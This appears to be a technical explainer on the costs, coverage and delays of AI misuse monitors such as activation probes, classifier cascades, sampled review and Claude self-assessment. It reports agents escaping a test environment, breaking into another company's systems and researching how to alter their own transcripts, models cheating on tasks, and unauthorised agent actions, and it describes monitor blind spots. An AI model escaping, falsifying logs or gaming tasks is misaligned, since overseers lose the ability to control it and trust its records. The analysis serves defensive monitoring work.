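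Each additional percentage point of traffic escalated adds 0.64 to the cost. Anthropic could lower the probe's threshold until it escalated 11% of traffic, twice the present share, and the system would still cost only 7. To save much more money, Anthropic would have to escalate less traffic or use a cheaper second stage, because making the probe cheaper would save almost nothing.

The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a 40-fold cost reduction for the final system relative to the single exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four systems. The rounded costs give a ratio of 43. A company replacing its old system would more naturally compare the final system with the previous generation, which costs about 29 times as much.

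Neither ratio above isolates the probe's savings, because Anthropic had also moved to newer classifiers and better software. The probe makes monitoring 18 times cheaper than running the same second stage on everything, and 8 times cheaper than using a small text classifier as the first stage. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also report a 100-fold cost reduction in a test on recorded exchanges. Since the second stage accounts for nearly all the cost, the probe in that test must have escalated only about 1% of exchanges.

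The formula assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length. But longer conversations give the probe more chances to cross its threshold, so the second stage may read more than 5.5% of all tokens. Anthropic doesn't report the lengths of escalated exchanges, but if they were twice the average, the final system would cost about 7 and the saving over the previous generation would be 14-fold.

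### As a share of the cost of serving the model

All these costs are relative to an older monitoring system, but a company setting prices needs to know how much monitoring adds to the cost of running the model. If the older system added 23.7%, as the early 2025 system did, the final system adds 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. Anthropic estimates roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

The two figures are close, but there are good reasons to doubt that the 23.7% carries over, including the cost of reading responses. In the 2025 estimate, responses made up only 3% of the tokens that the classifiers read, and so about 3% of their cost. Yet the cost rose by half when Anthropic had a larger model read the responses. If reading the prompts cost the same before and after, responses account for at least a third of the exchange classifier's cost (50 of 150).

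The likely explanation is that the 2025 estimate assumed the classifier would read each finished response in one go. A classifier that works during streaming has to read the response in many small batches, which uses the hardware less efficiently. The 23.7% may therefore understate the overhead of a streaming classifier in production.

A second stage built from Haiku 4.5 costs the same whichever model it protects, so its relative cost also depends on how expensive that model is to serve. Opus 4 had a list price five times that of Sonnet 4.5, the model in the shadow deployment. If prices reflect costs and the traffic is similar, a second stage that adds 1% to the cost of serving Opus 4 would add 5% to the cost of serving Sonnet 4.5.

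The price-list method from 2025 gives a lower figure. Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens when Anthropic ran the shadow deployment. If Haiku read 5.5% of exchanges, at the 2025 average length, it would add about 0.11 cents, or 1.6%, to the 6.7 cents that an average Sonnet exchange costs. But the same method gives 0.3% for Opus 4, a third of Anthropic's own estimate, so it probably leaves out some costs. A fair estimate is 1% to 5% for a model priced like Sonnet and about 1% for one priced like Opus 4.

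These figures cover only weapons-related content. If a company also monitors for another kind of misuse, the second probe itself costs almost nothing, but the traffic it escalates adds to f. If a probe for cyberattacks also escalated 5.5% of the traffic, and none of it was traffic the first probe had escalated, the cost of the second stage would double.

### OpenAI's two-tier filter

OpenAI has run a cascade that started without a probe. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a filter for biological threats that covers all traffic to the reasoning models gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. The first tier is a fast text classifier that decides whether the content is about biology. If it is, the second tier, a reasoning model, decides whether the user may see the response. The filter checks user messages, calls to external tools and final responses.

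Unlike Anthropic's first stage, which detects harm, OpenAI's detects a topic. This is easier, so a cheap classifier can do it well. In OpenAI's tests, the first tier caught 96% of biology-related conversations. But f can't fall much below the share of traffic that concerns biology. Even a student's question about cell division goes to the second tier, which is expensive because it writes out its reasoning before it decides.

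OpenAI's published test results aren't enough to calculate the cost. About 74% of the conversations that the first-tier filter flagged were really about biology, but that figure depends on how much of the test set was about biology. Suppose 2% of real traffic is about biology. If the same was true of the test set, the filter would escalate about 2.6% of real traffic. If half of the test set was about biology, the same results would imply a false positive rate of 34%, and the filter would escalate more than a third of real traffic. The system card gives neither the test set's share of biology conversations nor the escalation rate.

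Each tier also misses some cases. On a separate set of deliberately difficult cases, OpenAI's reasoning monitor caught about 84% of dangerous content. If the first tier escalated 96% of such cases, the two tiers together would catch about 80%. Anthropic sets its first stage to escalate the vast majority of known attacks, which raises f but protects the overall detection rate.

In July 2026, OpenAI added probes to the filter, but not to save money on the first tier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the first tier for the Sol and Terra models now has topical classifiers that read activations, in addition to an updated text classifier. It escalates a conversation if any of these classifiers flags it. Luna, a cheaper model, has only the text classifier. The filter now covers cybersecurity as well as biological and chemical threats.

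OpenAI still pays for the text classifier on every conversation, and f in the formula can only increase when a second detector can also trigger escalation. The probes therefore raise the total cost, mostly by adding work for the second tier. OpenAI says it added activation classifiers to make its safeguards against cyber abuse more robust, whereas Anthropic cut its costs by replacing a text classifier with a probe.

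OpenAI also pays to check each exchange at more than one point. On difficult test cases for GPT-5.6, the system caught the following shares:

| Domain | From the prompt | From the response | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If all three columns cover the same cases, checking the prompt as well as the response catches five more biology cases in every hundred, but less than one more in cybersecurity. Prompts can be far longer than responses, as they were in Anthropic's sample, so checking them may be an expensive way to catch a few more cyberattacks. However, a company that catches an attack from the prompt can stop it before the model writes anything.

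The formula leaves out the effect of refusals on users. OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, but acknowledges that they also interfere with harmless users. It therefore lets users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

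## What do sampled checks and after-the-fact reviews save, and what do they miss?

Checking a random 5% of traffic costs about 5% as much as checking everything, but is a poor way to stop individual attacks. It works much better for finding people who repeatedly misuse a service and for measuring how much an always-on monitor misses.

### The odds of catching an incident

Suppose a company picks each exchange (a prompt and the response to it) for review with probability p, independently of the others. An incident spread over k exchanges escapes only if the company picks none of them, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of seeing at least one is therefore

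1 − (1 − p)^k

| Exchanges in the incident (k) | 1% sample | 5% sample | 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful exchange. If it recognises only 80% of them, a 5% sample works like a 4% sample, and the chance of catching the 20-exchange incident falls from 64% to 56%.

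They also hold only if one exchange is enough to reveal the incident. A careful attacker can split a job into requests that look harmless individually. If a reviewer needs to see at least two of the 20 exchanges to recognize the incident, a 5% sample succeeds only 26% of the time. A company can get around this by reviewing the rest of an account's history whenever one exchange looks odd, but only if it has kept that history. Anthropic retains nothing under its contracts with some business customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company has started testing a product for these customers that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

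Sampling whole accounts instead of single exchanges lets the company see evidence scattered across many exchanges, but sending more requests no longer makes an abuser more likely to be caught. If the company reads everything from a random 5% of accounts, it has a 5% chance of catching a given abuser, however many requests that person sends.

### Slow abuse, single answers and fast agents

Sampling has many chances to catch persistent abuse. Suppose an account would send 50 harmful requests a day for a month, or 1,500 in all. A 5% sample will first include one of these requests after 20, on average. If the company takes another day to review the case and close the account, about 70 requests get through, and closing the account prevents the other 1,430.

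Much serious misuse takes many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and surveillance systems for tracking dissidents. These are among the most notable cases Anthropic found, so they don't show how common such operations are among all misuse. The people behind them can also spread their requests over many accounts, and unless the company can link those accounts, it will close only one with each discovery.

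Sampling has only one chance to catch a single harmful answer, so a 5% sample misses it 95% of the time. Even when the sample includes it, the user probably already has the information. The company can't take the answer back, though it can still ban the user or tell the authorities.

An agent that acts every five seconds completes 20 actions in under two minutes. The sample will probably include one of them, but the agent may have finished before anyone reads it. Reviewing every action doesn't remove this delay if the agent keeps working in the meantime, as it does under OpenAI's misalignment monitor. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for developers who build on its models, warns that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions and tells developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential steps.

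Coverage matters as well as speed. A random sample gives information only about the traffic it is drawn from, so even a large, careful one would not reveal that a monitor or filter is missing elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's misalignment monitor doesn't cover requests sent through Chat Completions, one of the company's programming interfaces, although other safety checks still apply there. At Anthropic, the filters for biological weapons were off during 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

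### Sampling is not always the cheap option

If reviewing all traffic with a large prompted monitor doubles the cost of the service, reviewing a 5% sample adds about 5%. Anthropic's cascade of a probe and a text classifier checks all traffic and adds roughly 1% to 5%, depending on the model. For a known harm with plenty of labelled examples, sampling therefore costs at least as much as the cascade and catches far less.

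A general model reviewing a sample can check for anything included in its instructions, whereas Anthropic's cascade looks for content related to weapons. The review can also run when hardware is idle, because nobody is waiting for the verdict.

A later reviewer can also see what followed the response. OpenAI describes a method for searching real conversations for failures that nobody thought to test for. A reasoning model checks the user's reactions for signs that the response did not help. It can find problems even when users haven't noticed anything wrong. A monitor that has to decide during the response can't use this evidence, because the user hasn't reacted yet.

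### Measuring what the always-on monitor misses

Reviewing the exchanges that an always-on monitor flags shows how many flags are false, but not how many harmful exchanges the monitor missed. To find that out, the company has to look at exchanges the monitor did not flag.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own internal traffic. Activation probes form the lowest layer, and a language model reviews everything they flag, plus a random 5% of what they do not flag. Each miss the reviewer finds in the random sample represents about 20 in the traffic as a whole. Three misses would suggest about 60 in total, but with numbers this small the 95% confidence interval runs from 12 to 175.

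Finding no harmful exchanges in a sample only puts an upper limit on the rate of misses. Let m be the share of unflagged exchanges that are harmful. The chance that n sampled unflagged exchanges include no harmful ones is (1 − m)^n, which is close to e^(−mn) when m is small. This drops to 5% when mn is about 3, so a company that reviews n exchanges and finds no misses can say with 95% confidence that m is below about 3/n. For 50,000 exchanges, the limit is 60 per million.

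Whether 60 misses per million is reassuring depends on how rare the harm is. In the earlier example, 100 of a million daily requests are harmful. If a probe catches 90 of them, the true miss rate is 10 per million, and a sample of 50,000 would contain no misses about 61% of the time. But such a sample can't rule out 60 misses per million, so as far as the company knows, the probe may have caught only 90 of 150 harmful requests, or 60%. To lower the limit to 10 misses per million, the company would need to sample 300,000 exchanges and find no misses.

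A sample of 50,000 conversations is large enough to catch more common failures, such as the serious misbehaviour that OpenAI found in 42 of 50,319 simulated coding tasks, but far too small for the rarest ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* notes that risks appearing once in tens of millions of conversations are hard to catch. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, a company would have to review 30 million. Having Claude Haiku 4.5 read a conversation of average length in Anthropic's 2025 sample costs about 2 cents at list price. At that rate, reviewing 30 million conversations would cost $600,000, compared with $1,000 for 50,000.

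These limits apply only to misses that the reviewer would have recognised. If it recognises half of them, the limit for 50,000 clean exchanges doubles to 120 per million. If a disguise gets past both the probe and the reviewer, a larger sample doesn't help, so the reviewer should work differently from the monitor it is checking.

The limit depends on the number of exchanges reviewed, not their share of traffic, so a large service can sample much less than 5%. In Anthropic's shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Adding a random 5% of the rest would have raised that to 10.2% and nearly doubled the cost of the second stage. Adding a random 0.5% would have raised the cost by less than a tenth and, at a million exchanges a day, supplied 50,000 unflagged exchanges in 11 days. The higher rate makes more sense when traffic is lighter or when the company also wants the sample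 to catch incidents.

The company can find more misses with the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily from exchanges that score just below the threshold. Suppose this band contains 10% of the unflagged traffic and 80% of the misses. Reviewing 25% of the band and 2.8% of everything else takes about as many reviews as a uniform 5% sample but finds about four times as many misses. The estimate stays correct if the company adjusts for each group's sampling rate. The company still has to sample low-scoring exchanges, because a successfully disguised exchange is likely to score low.

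### Claude's self-assessment

Sampling saves money because a capable reviewer is expensive, and most of that expense comes from reading the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method that avoids the reading by having Claude judge each conversation itself, just after responding.

The service adds a short instruction to the end of the conversation, such as "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and, in one sentence, what led to the assessment. The user doesn't see this exchange, and it isn't included in the later conversation.

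A separate reviewer would first have to process the whole conversation. Lockwood (2026), in *What are KV caches really?*, explains that this step causes the pause before a chatbot starts to answer. Claude has just processed the conversation, and the results are still in the key-value cache, so it only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. Diogo (2026), in *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me*, argues that rereading cached text costs the provider close to nothing, even though it accounts for much of what developers pay to run agents.

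If the instruction takes 30 tokens and the assessment 40, then at the list prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet they would add about 1% to the cost of the average exchange in Anthropic's 2025 sample, which was about 20,000 tokens long, and about 15% to the cost of an exchange with a 500-token prompt and a 200-token response. On production traffic the added computation is under 2%, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The article also says the output is only about 10 tokens, which would cover the labels but hardly a sentence of explanation.

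At that price, Anthropic can review every conversation for less than half the cost of checking a 5% sample with a separate model of similar ability. But the saving depends on running the assessment before the service clears the cache to free scarce memory, so the assessment can't wait until demand is low, as a sampled check can.

#### What the 78% and 94% measure

Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's self-assessments with those of a stronger prompted classifier. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority.

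The self-assessment scores measure agreement with a stronger classifier, so a harmful conversation that both overlook doesn't lower them. The training makes this more of a concern. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, write example assessments based on the full safety rules, and trained Claude to imitate them. In a second stage, Claude earned rewards for, among other things, correct categories and a priority score close to Mythos Preview's. If Mythos Preview doesn't recognize a harm, Claude's assessments would probably miss it too.

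Other results suggest that Claude has learned more than a list of forbidden topics. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or higher. Detection also improved with model size, rising from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest at the same false positive rate. Anthropic must have used a different test here, since Fable 5 scored 78%, but the trend suggests that the method would be of little use on small, cheap models.

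A false positive rate of 1% is far too high for blocking users (Anthropic's weapons cascade flags only 0.05% of exchanges), so Anthropic instead groups the flags by organisation every day and sends accounts with repeated high-risk flags to its safety team.

Grouping flags by customer makes a noisy signal useful. An honest customer with 1,000 conversations a day would get about 10 flags, while a customer with the same volume but 5% harmful conversations would get about 48, a clear difference. One harmful conversation among 1,000 would raise the expected total only to about 11, so it would stand out only if it had a high priority score. Self-assessment covers every conversation, but at this stage its strength, like that of a random sample, is finding repeated abuse. The comparison is less clear for customers in fields such as security research, whose harmless work may raise many flags. For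 them, an administrator can add a note to the instruction naming the systems the customer may test, and Claude then flags only attacks on other targets.

#### What it has found

Anthropic has used self-assessment since June 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and has helped improve the company's other classifiers. 凤凰网 describes one investigation in which it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to automate scams in which criminals win victims' trust before stealing their money. It has also recorded attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models, and cases in which Claude took actions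 the user had not authorised.

A sample of one exchange in 10,000 would have included about ten of the violations in the child abuse case. For abuse on this scale, having a reviewer that recognises the harm matters more than checking every exchange. Full coverage is more valuable against operations that make only a few dozen requests, which a small sample would probably miss.

### How self-assessment compares with probes

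| | Probe | Self-assessment | 5% sample with a large prompted monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute overhead | About 0.001% on Gemma 3 27B | Under 2% | About 5% |
| Share of traffic | All | All | 5% |
| When the verdict arrives | With each token | Just after the response | Minutes to days later |
| What a human reviewer receives | A score | Type of harm, priority, whether Claude refused, one-sentence explanation | Whatever the instruction asks for |

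Self-assessment needs more than a thousand times as much computation as a linear probe, though both are cheap enough for a company to run on everything. The difference in timing matters more, because a probe can interrupt a response before the dangerous part. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells monitoring tools, uses probes on agents to detect in real time when a model is cheating on its task.

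Anthropic also tested self-assessment as a way to block attacks, but the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网, because attackers can see which request triggered a block and keep rewording it until one version gets through. When the assessment runs in the background and the verdict comes later, they don't get this feedback, but the first harmful answers get out.

The explanation reduces the work of reviewing flags. A probe trained on weapons content gives only a number, and someone has to read the conversation to interpret it. With a category and a sentence of explanation, the safety team can sort thousands of flags before opening any of them. The team can also use them to notice a kind of harm for which nobody has built a probe yet. But the model writes the sentence on request, so it doesn't prove what caused the flag.

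An obvious objection to self-assessment is that the model is judging itself. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a separate moderation model is at least isolated from the trick that persuaded the main model to cooperate. With self-assessment, that trick is still in the conversation Claude is asked to review.

Some evidence suggests that a model can recognise harm in a request it has just answered. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* tested older models and found that they often answered questions they correctly identified as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 and more than half the time for Mistral Large. Refusing and recognising harm are evidently different skills, and an attack that defeats one may leave the other working. The same study found that asking a general model whether a question was harmful worked much better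 than the specialised moderation products on the market.

This evidence concerns misuse by people. The objection is much stronger when the model is misbehaving, because a model that deceives its user in a response could also deceive the company in its assessment. Claude did report some of its own unauthorised actions in self-assessments, but any it did not report would be missing from the results. Anthropic could estimate how many were missed by having a different model review a random sample of the conversations Claude rated harmless.

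## Does monitoring slow the service down?

In the most detailed published test, a probe inside the serving software added about 1% to the wait before a response begins and less than 0.5% to the time between tokens. Users are more likely to notice the pause when a probe escalates a request, or the delay when a company holds text back until it passes a check.

### Three kinds of delay

The time to first token is how long a user waits before any text appears. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) measures it from when the request is sent, so it includes queueing time as well as prefill. The time between tokens determines how fast the text appears after that. The third delay, the escalation pause, affects only requests that a first monitor sends to a second, and only if the service waits for the second monitor's verdict.

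*ADTGuard* (2026) reports tests of a streaming monitor. Without the monitor, the model produced its first token after 104 milliseconds and then one every 19 milliseconds, so a 1,024-token response took about 19 seconds.

| Monitor | Time to first token | Time between tokens | Escalation pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Almost unchanged; a suffix probe needs a short extra pass | Almost unchanged | None, unless the service waits for a second check |
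| Separate classifier in parallel | Unchanged if it finishes before the main model has read the prompt | Unchanged, but its verdict lags behind the text | None, unless the service waits for a second check |
| Blocking classifier | Longer by the time it takes to read the prompt | Text arrives late, in batches or all at once, if it also checks the response | None of its own, since every request already waits |
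| After-the-fact check | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) found only two single-stage methods that might delay the response when checking prompts. These are the suffix probe and the retrained final layer, which both add a question that the main model has to process. A small separate classifier also reads slightly more text than the main model does, but it is faster and can run at the same time.

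Running a classifier in parallel with the main model shortens the user's wait. If the main model needs 104 milliseconds to produce its first token and the classifier needs 40, a blocking classifier makes the user wait 144 milliseconds and a parallel one 104. If the classifier needs 300 milliseconds, the waits are 404 and 300, assuming the service holds the first token until the classifier finishes.

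Probes also add less delay than separate classifiers when monitoring responses, because a probe scores each token during the main model's own pass, while a separate classifier lags by at least one forward pass. But the model computes a token's activations only when it reads that token back in, so a service that scores every token before sending it must run one token behind, a delay of about 19 milliseconds at the speed above.

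### What developers have measured

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe built into vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving language models. The probe reads three of the model's layers through a small attention network. Ant Group tested it on its Ling-3.0-flash model with 8,192-token prompts, 1,024-token responses and up to 32 simultaneous requests. ADTGuard, a heavier monitor that also checks every token, was tested with 1,000-token prompts and 1,024-token responses.

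In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured the delay caused by copying activations out of the model. They tested models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on an Nvidia H100 chip, at 1 to 256 requests per second. They compared their own tool, DMI-Lib, with *vLLM Hook*, an add-on for vLLM, and with the debugging interface of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving software. All three copied every layer's activations to the host computer's memory.

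| Test | Method | Load | Time to first token | Time between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SingProbe Technical Report* | Scores activations inside the serving software | 1 to 32 simultaneous requests | +0.9% to +2.3% | +0.2% to +0.5% |
| *ADTGuard* | Runs a heavier check on every token | 1,000 tokens in, 1,024 out | +23% | +12% |
| Yu and colleagues | Copies activations with DMI-Lib | Up to 16 requests per second | Close to unmonitored | Less than +10% |
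| Yu and colleagues | Copies activations with vLLM Hook | 1 request per second | 10 to 15 times as long | 5 to 8 times higher |
| Yu and colleagues | Copies activations with TensorRT-LLM's debugging interface | 1 request per second | No figure at this load | About twice as long |

SingProbe's largest measured increases in time to first token came from tests with two and four simultaneous requests, where the results varied by more than the increase. At the other loads, the increase was 0.9% to 1.3%. Goodfire reports a similar figure for its commercial monitors, with four probes adding less than 2% latency on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

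ADTGuard added about 2.4 seconds to a 19-second response. SingProbe, at its highest relative overhead, would add about 0.1 seconds to the same response.

In Yu and colleagues' test, vLLM Hook made the model wait while it copied each layer's activations, and prevented the chip from replaying a prepared sequence of operations. Its poor results therefore don't show that probes themselves are slow. *vLLM Hook* reports much lower latency, whatever the prompt length, when the tool copies only the last token's activations. That would suit a suffix probe but not one that scores every token.

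Copying a model's hidden states sometimes causes little slowdown. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* compares DMI with vLLM's built-in extraction feature on a 4-billion-parameter model and one Nvidia A100 chip. The built-in feature slowed prompt processing by 20% to 42%. DMI slowed it by 14% with one prompt at a time and by less than 3% in batches of 16 or 32. DMI's developers produced these results, and they had more reason to tune their own tool than its rivals.

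A company that only needs a score can avoid most of this copying by running the probe where the activations already are.

When a monitoring system copies more data than the connection can carry, it must either slow the service down or skip some of the data. Yu and colleagues overloaded DMI-Lib by recording 325 points in a model during prefill, and processing took about seven to eight times as long as normal. Skipping some requests reduced the overhead from 692% to 56%. Skipping is acceptable for research, but a safety monitor that skips requests is no longer always on, and it would miss them at the busiest times.

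#### Why a small slowdown can grow

Because the time to first token includes queueing, a monitor can delay a busy service by more than its own running time. In the simplest queueing model, with one server and random arrivals, the average time from arrival to completion is

S / (1 − ρ)

where S is the time needed to process one request and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. Suppose a monitor makes each request take 1% longer. If the server was busy half the time, the average total time rises by about 2%. If it was busy 90% of the time, it rises by about 11%. Real services process requests in batches, so these figures are only illustrative, but they explain why a test with a few simultaneous requests may underestimate the delay at peak load. A company can prevent this by adding about 1% more hardware.

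Separate classifiers can also compete with the model for hardware. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compares probes on a 3-billion-parameter model with classifiers that screen each prompt before the model starts. Peak memory use was 6.5 to 7 gigabytes with a probe and 22.8 gigabytes with the largest classifier, which has 8 billion parameters. That classifier is more than twice the size of the model it protects, so screening would take up most of the time to first token.

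### When 5.5% of requests wait

In Anthropic's shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Suppose the second check takes 300 milliseconds and each escalated request waits for it once, before the first token. The average wait then rises by

0.055 × 300 = 16.5 milliseconds

Of every 1,000 requests, 55 wait the full 300 milliseconds and the other 945 don't wait at all. The average delay is 16.5 milliseconds, which hardly anyone would notice, but the 300-millisecond waits matter if the company has promised a 95th-percentile time, meaning a time that 95% of requests must meet.

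| Time to first token | If every request normally takes 500 ms | If requests normally range evenly from 200 to 1,000 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 500 → 517 ms | 600 → 617 ms |
| 95th percentile | 500 → 800 ms | 960 → 977 ms |
| 99th percentile | 500 → 800 ms | 992 → 1,155 ms |

In the first case, the escalated requests become the slowest 5.5%, so the 95th percentile rises by the full 300 milliseconds. In the second, many escalated requests were already fast and still take less time than slow requests the probe didn't flag, so the 95th percentile barely changes and the delay shows up mainly at the 99th.

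The second case assumes that escalation is unrelated to how long a request takes. But long prompts take longer to process and give a probe more chances to fire. If the escalated requests were already the slowest 5.5%, the 95th percentile would rise from 960 to 1,260 milliseconds. A company therefore needs to measure the delay on its own traffic, because the escalation rate and the length of the check are not enough to predict it.

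The company could also meet its target without helping many users. In the first case, cutting the escalation rate from 5.5% to 4.9% would bring the 95th percentile back to 500 milliseconds, but nearly as many people would still wait.

Pauses also add up over a conversation. If each exchange has an independent 5.5% chance of escalation, 68% of conversations with 20 exchanges will include at least one pause. In practice, people such as biologists and security researchers will probably experience more pauses than other users.

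### Holding text back or cutting it off

Some escalations happen after the response has begun. The service then has to either keep sending text to the user while the second check runs or pause until the check finishes.

The safest option is to hold the whole response until a monitor has cleared it. For the 1,024-token response above, the user would wait 19 seconds, plus the time for the check, before seeing any text. If the service instead streams the text and can cut it off partway, the user can start reading after a tenth of a second but may see harmful text before the check finishes. At 19 milliseconds per token, a check that takes 300 milliseconds lets through about 16 tokens, or roughly a dozen words. A check that takes five seconds lets through more than 260 tokens, enough for several steps of a dangerous procedure.

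A short buffer avoids much of this problem. If the service displays text 16 tokens behind the model, a 300-millisecond check can finish before the flagged token reaches the user. Every user waits an extra 300 milliseconds for the response to begin, but the text then appears at normal speed. This works well for a quick classifier, but a buffer long enough for a five-second check would be annoying in a chat.

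Cutting off a response also makes false alarms more disruptive. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that in streaming, a single flag blocks all the text that follows, so one mistake can ruin a long, harmless answer. They therefore train the probe with an especially heavy penalty for confident false alarms. OpenAI pauses the text and resumes it if the second check finds no harm, so most false alarms cause only a short delay.

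A probe may also let the company start the slower check before any harmful text appears. Ant Group's team took 500 requests with partial responses that were still harmless, recorded the probe's score, and had the model continue each one eight times. In the lowest range of scores, about 2% of the continuations became harmful, compared with 43% in the highest. Most of the examples came from responses that had originally turned harmful, so the rates would be much lower in ordinary traffic. Because more than half of the continuations stayed harmless even in the highest range, a high score is a good reason to start the slower check early but not to block the response.

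In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) test another compromise at Nvidia. Their monitor checks for conflicting instructions, such as an email that tells an agent to ignore its developer's rules. The main model starts working while a second copy checks the input. If the check finds a conflict, the service discards the unfinished work, adds a warning and starts again. This adds almost no delay to harmless requests, but flagged ones take longer because of the restart. The monitor doesn't check the finished response. Their alternative reviews a complete draft and can catch more kinds of failure, but it adds a step to every request.

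### Agents can wait, but alarms can't

A company has more reason to wait for the monitor's verdict before letting an agent take a risky action than before showing text to a user, because the service can discard an unfinished paragraph but can't recall a sent email. The wait also matters less for agents because nobody is watching each word appear.

If an agent makes 200 calls to a model during a one-hour task and a probe escalates 5.5% of them, the task pauses 11 times. At 300 milliseconds each, the pauses add 3.3 seconds. Even a check that takes ten seconds would add less than two minutes, or about 3%. The company can therefore use a slower and more capable second monitor than it could in a chat.

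A late alarm can do far more harm than a slower service. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running then, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. With that much warning, a monitor that took ten minutes would have been almost as useful as one that took a second, as long as it ran during the task.

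A review after the task would have come too late. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system of this kind, which OpenAI was using in March to examine its internal coding agents' work only after each session ended. By October, OpenAI was using a layered system meant to let staff intervene before an incident becomes worse.

Delay also gives an agent time to interfere with the evidence. Henry reports that the agents in the July incident researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. A probe that scores activations during the task doesn't depend on the transcript staying accurate.

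Goodfire proposes using probes to pause agents that are cheating on a task, and describes a second language model as too slow and expensive for checking everything. But pauses add little delay only if they are short or rare. Goodfire found cheating in 50% to 96% of runs by three open-weight models on common tests, so a perfect monitor would have paused at least half of those runs. If a person takes 30 minutes to approve each restart, mistakenly pausing 5% of harmless runs adds an average of 1.5 minutes per harmless run.

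## What does it take to build and maintain the monitor?

Most of the cost of a probe comes from building and maintaining it. A text classifier needs much of the same work, but a probe also requires the company to collect activations and modify the software that serves the model.

| Step | Text classifier | Probe | Repeat for the probe when the model changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the harm | Yes | Yes | No |
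| Label examples | Yes | Yes, or reuse the classifier's | Only to add new kinds of attack |
| Collect activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Train | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set the threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change the serving software | Little, since it runs separately | Yes | If the architecture changes |
| Run in shadow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test with attackers | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least in part |

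### Defining the harm and labelling examples

The company first has to write down what counts as harmful. This is difficult in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. At Google, security experts labelled attack requests, such as questions about how to carry out an SQL injection (a common way to break into a database), along with harmless requests that resembled them. If the definition changes, the company has to relabel examples and retrain the monitor.

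Kramár and colleagues list a small training set of 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. Validation and testing used more than 60,000 prompts, about 21,000 of which the team generated by applying known jailbreaks to its attack prompts. The team also had to keep training material out of the tests, which left 436 of the 2,147 long attack prompts, because the other 1,711 came from questions already in the training set.

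Anthropic already had training data for the probe from its text classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no labels with probabilities from a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, though the original labels worked about as well. They used about a quarter of the exchanges, and adding more didn't improve the probe. A company that has built a text classifier can therefore train a probe for the same harm with little or no new labelling.

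### Activations are too large to keep

Next, the company records the model's activations on the labelled texts. For Gemma 3 27B, these take up about 0.67 megabytes per token (62 layers × 5,376 numbers × 2 bytes), or about 11 kilobytes for a single layer. If Google's 3,175 training examples averaged 1,000 tokens, storing their activations from a model of this size would take 34 gigabytes for one layer and 2.1 terabytes for all 62.

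Kramár and colleagues recommend saving the activations to disk when a probe reads only one layer. They could then try many probe designs without rerunning Gemini, using small machines for training and ordinary processors for evaluation. Anthropic's probes read every layer, and they suggest this is why Anthropic prefers to generate activations during training instead of saving them.

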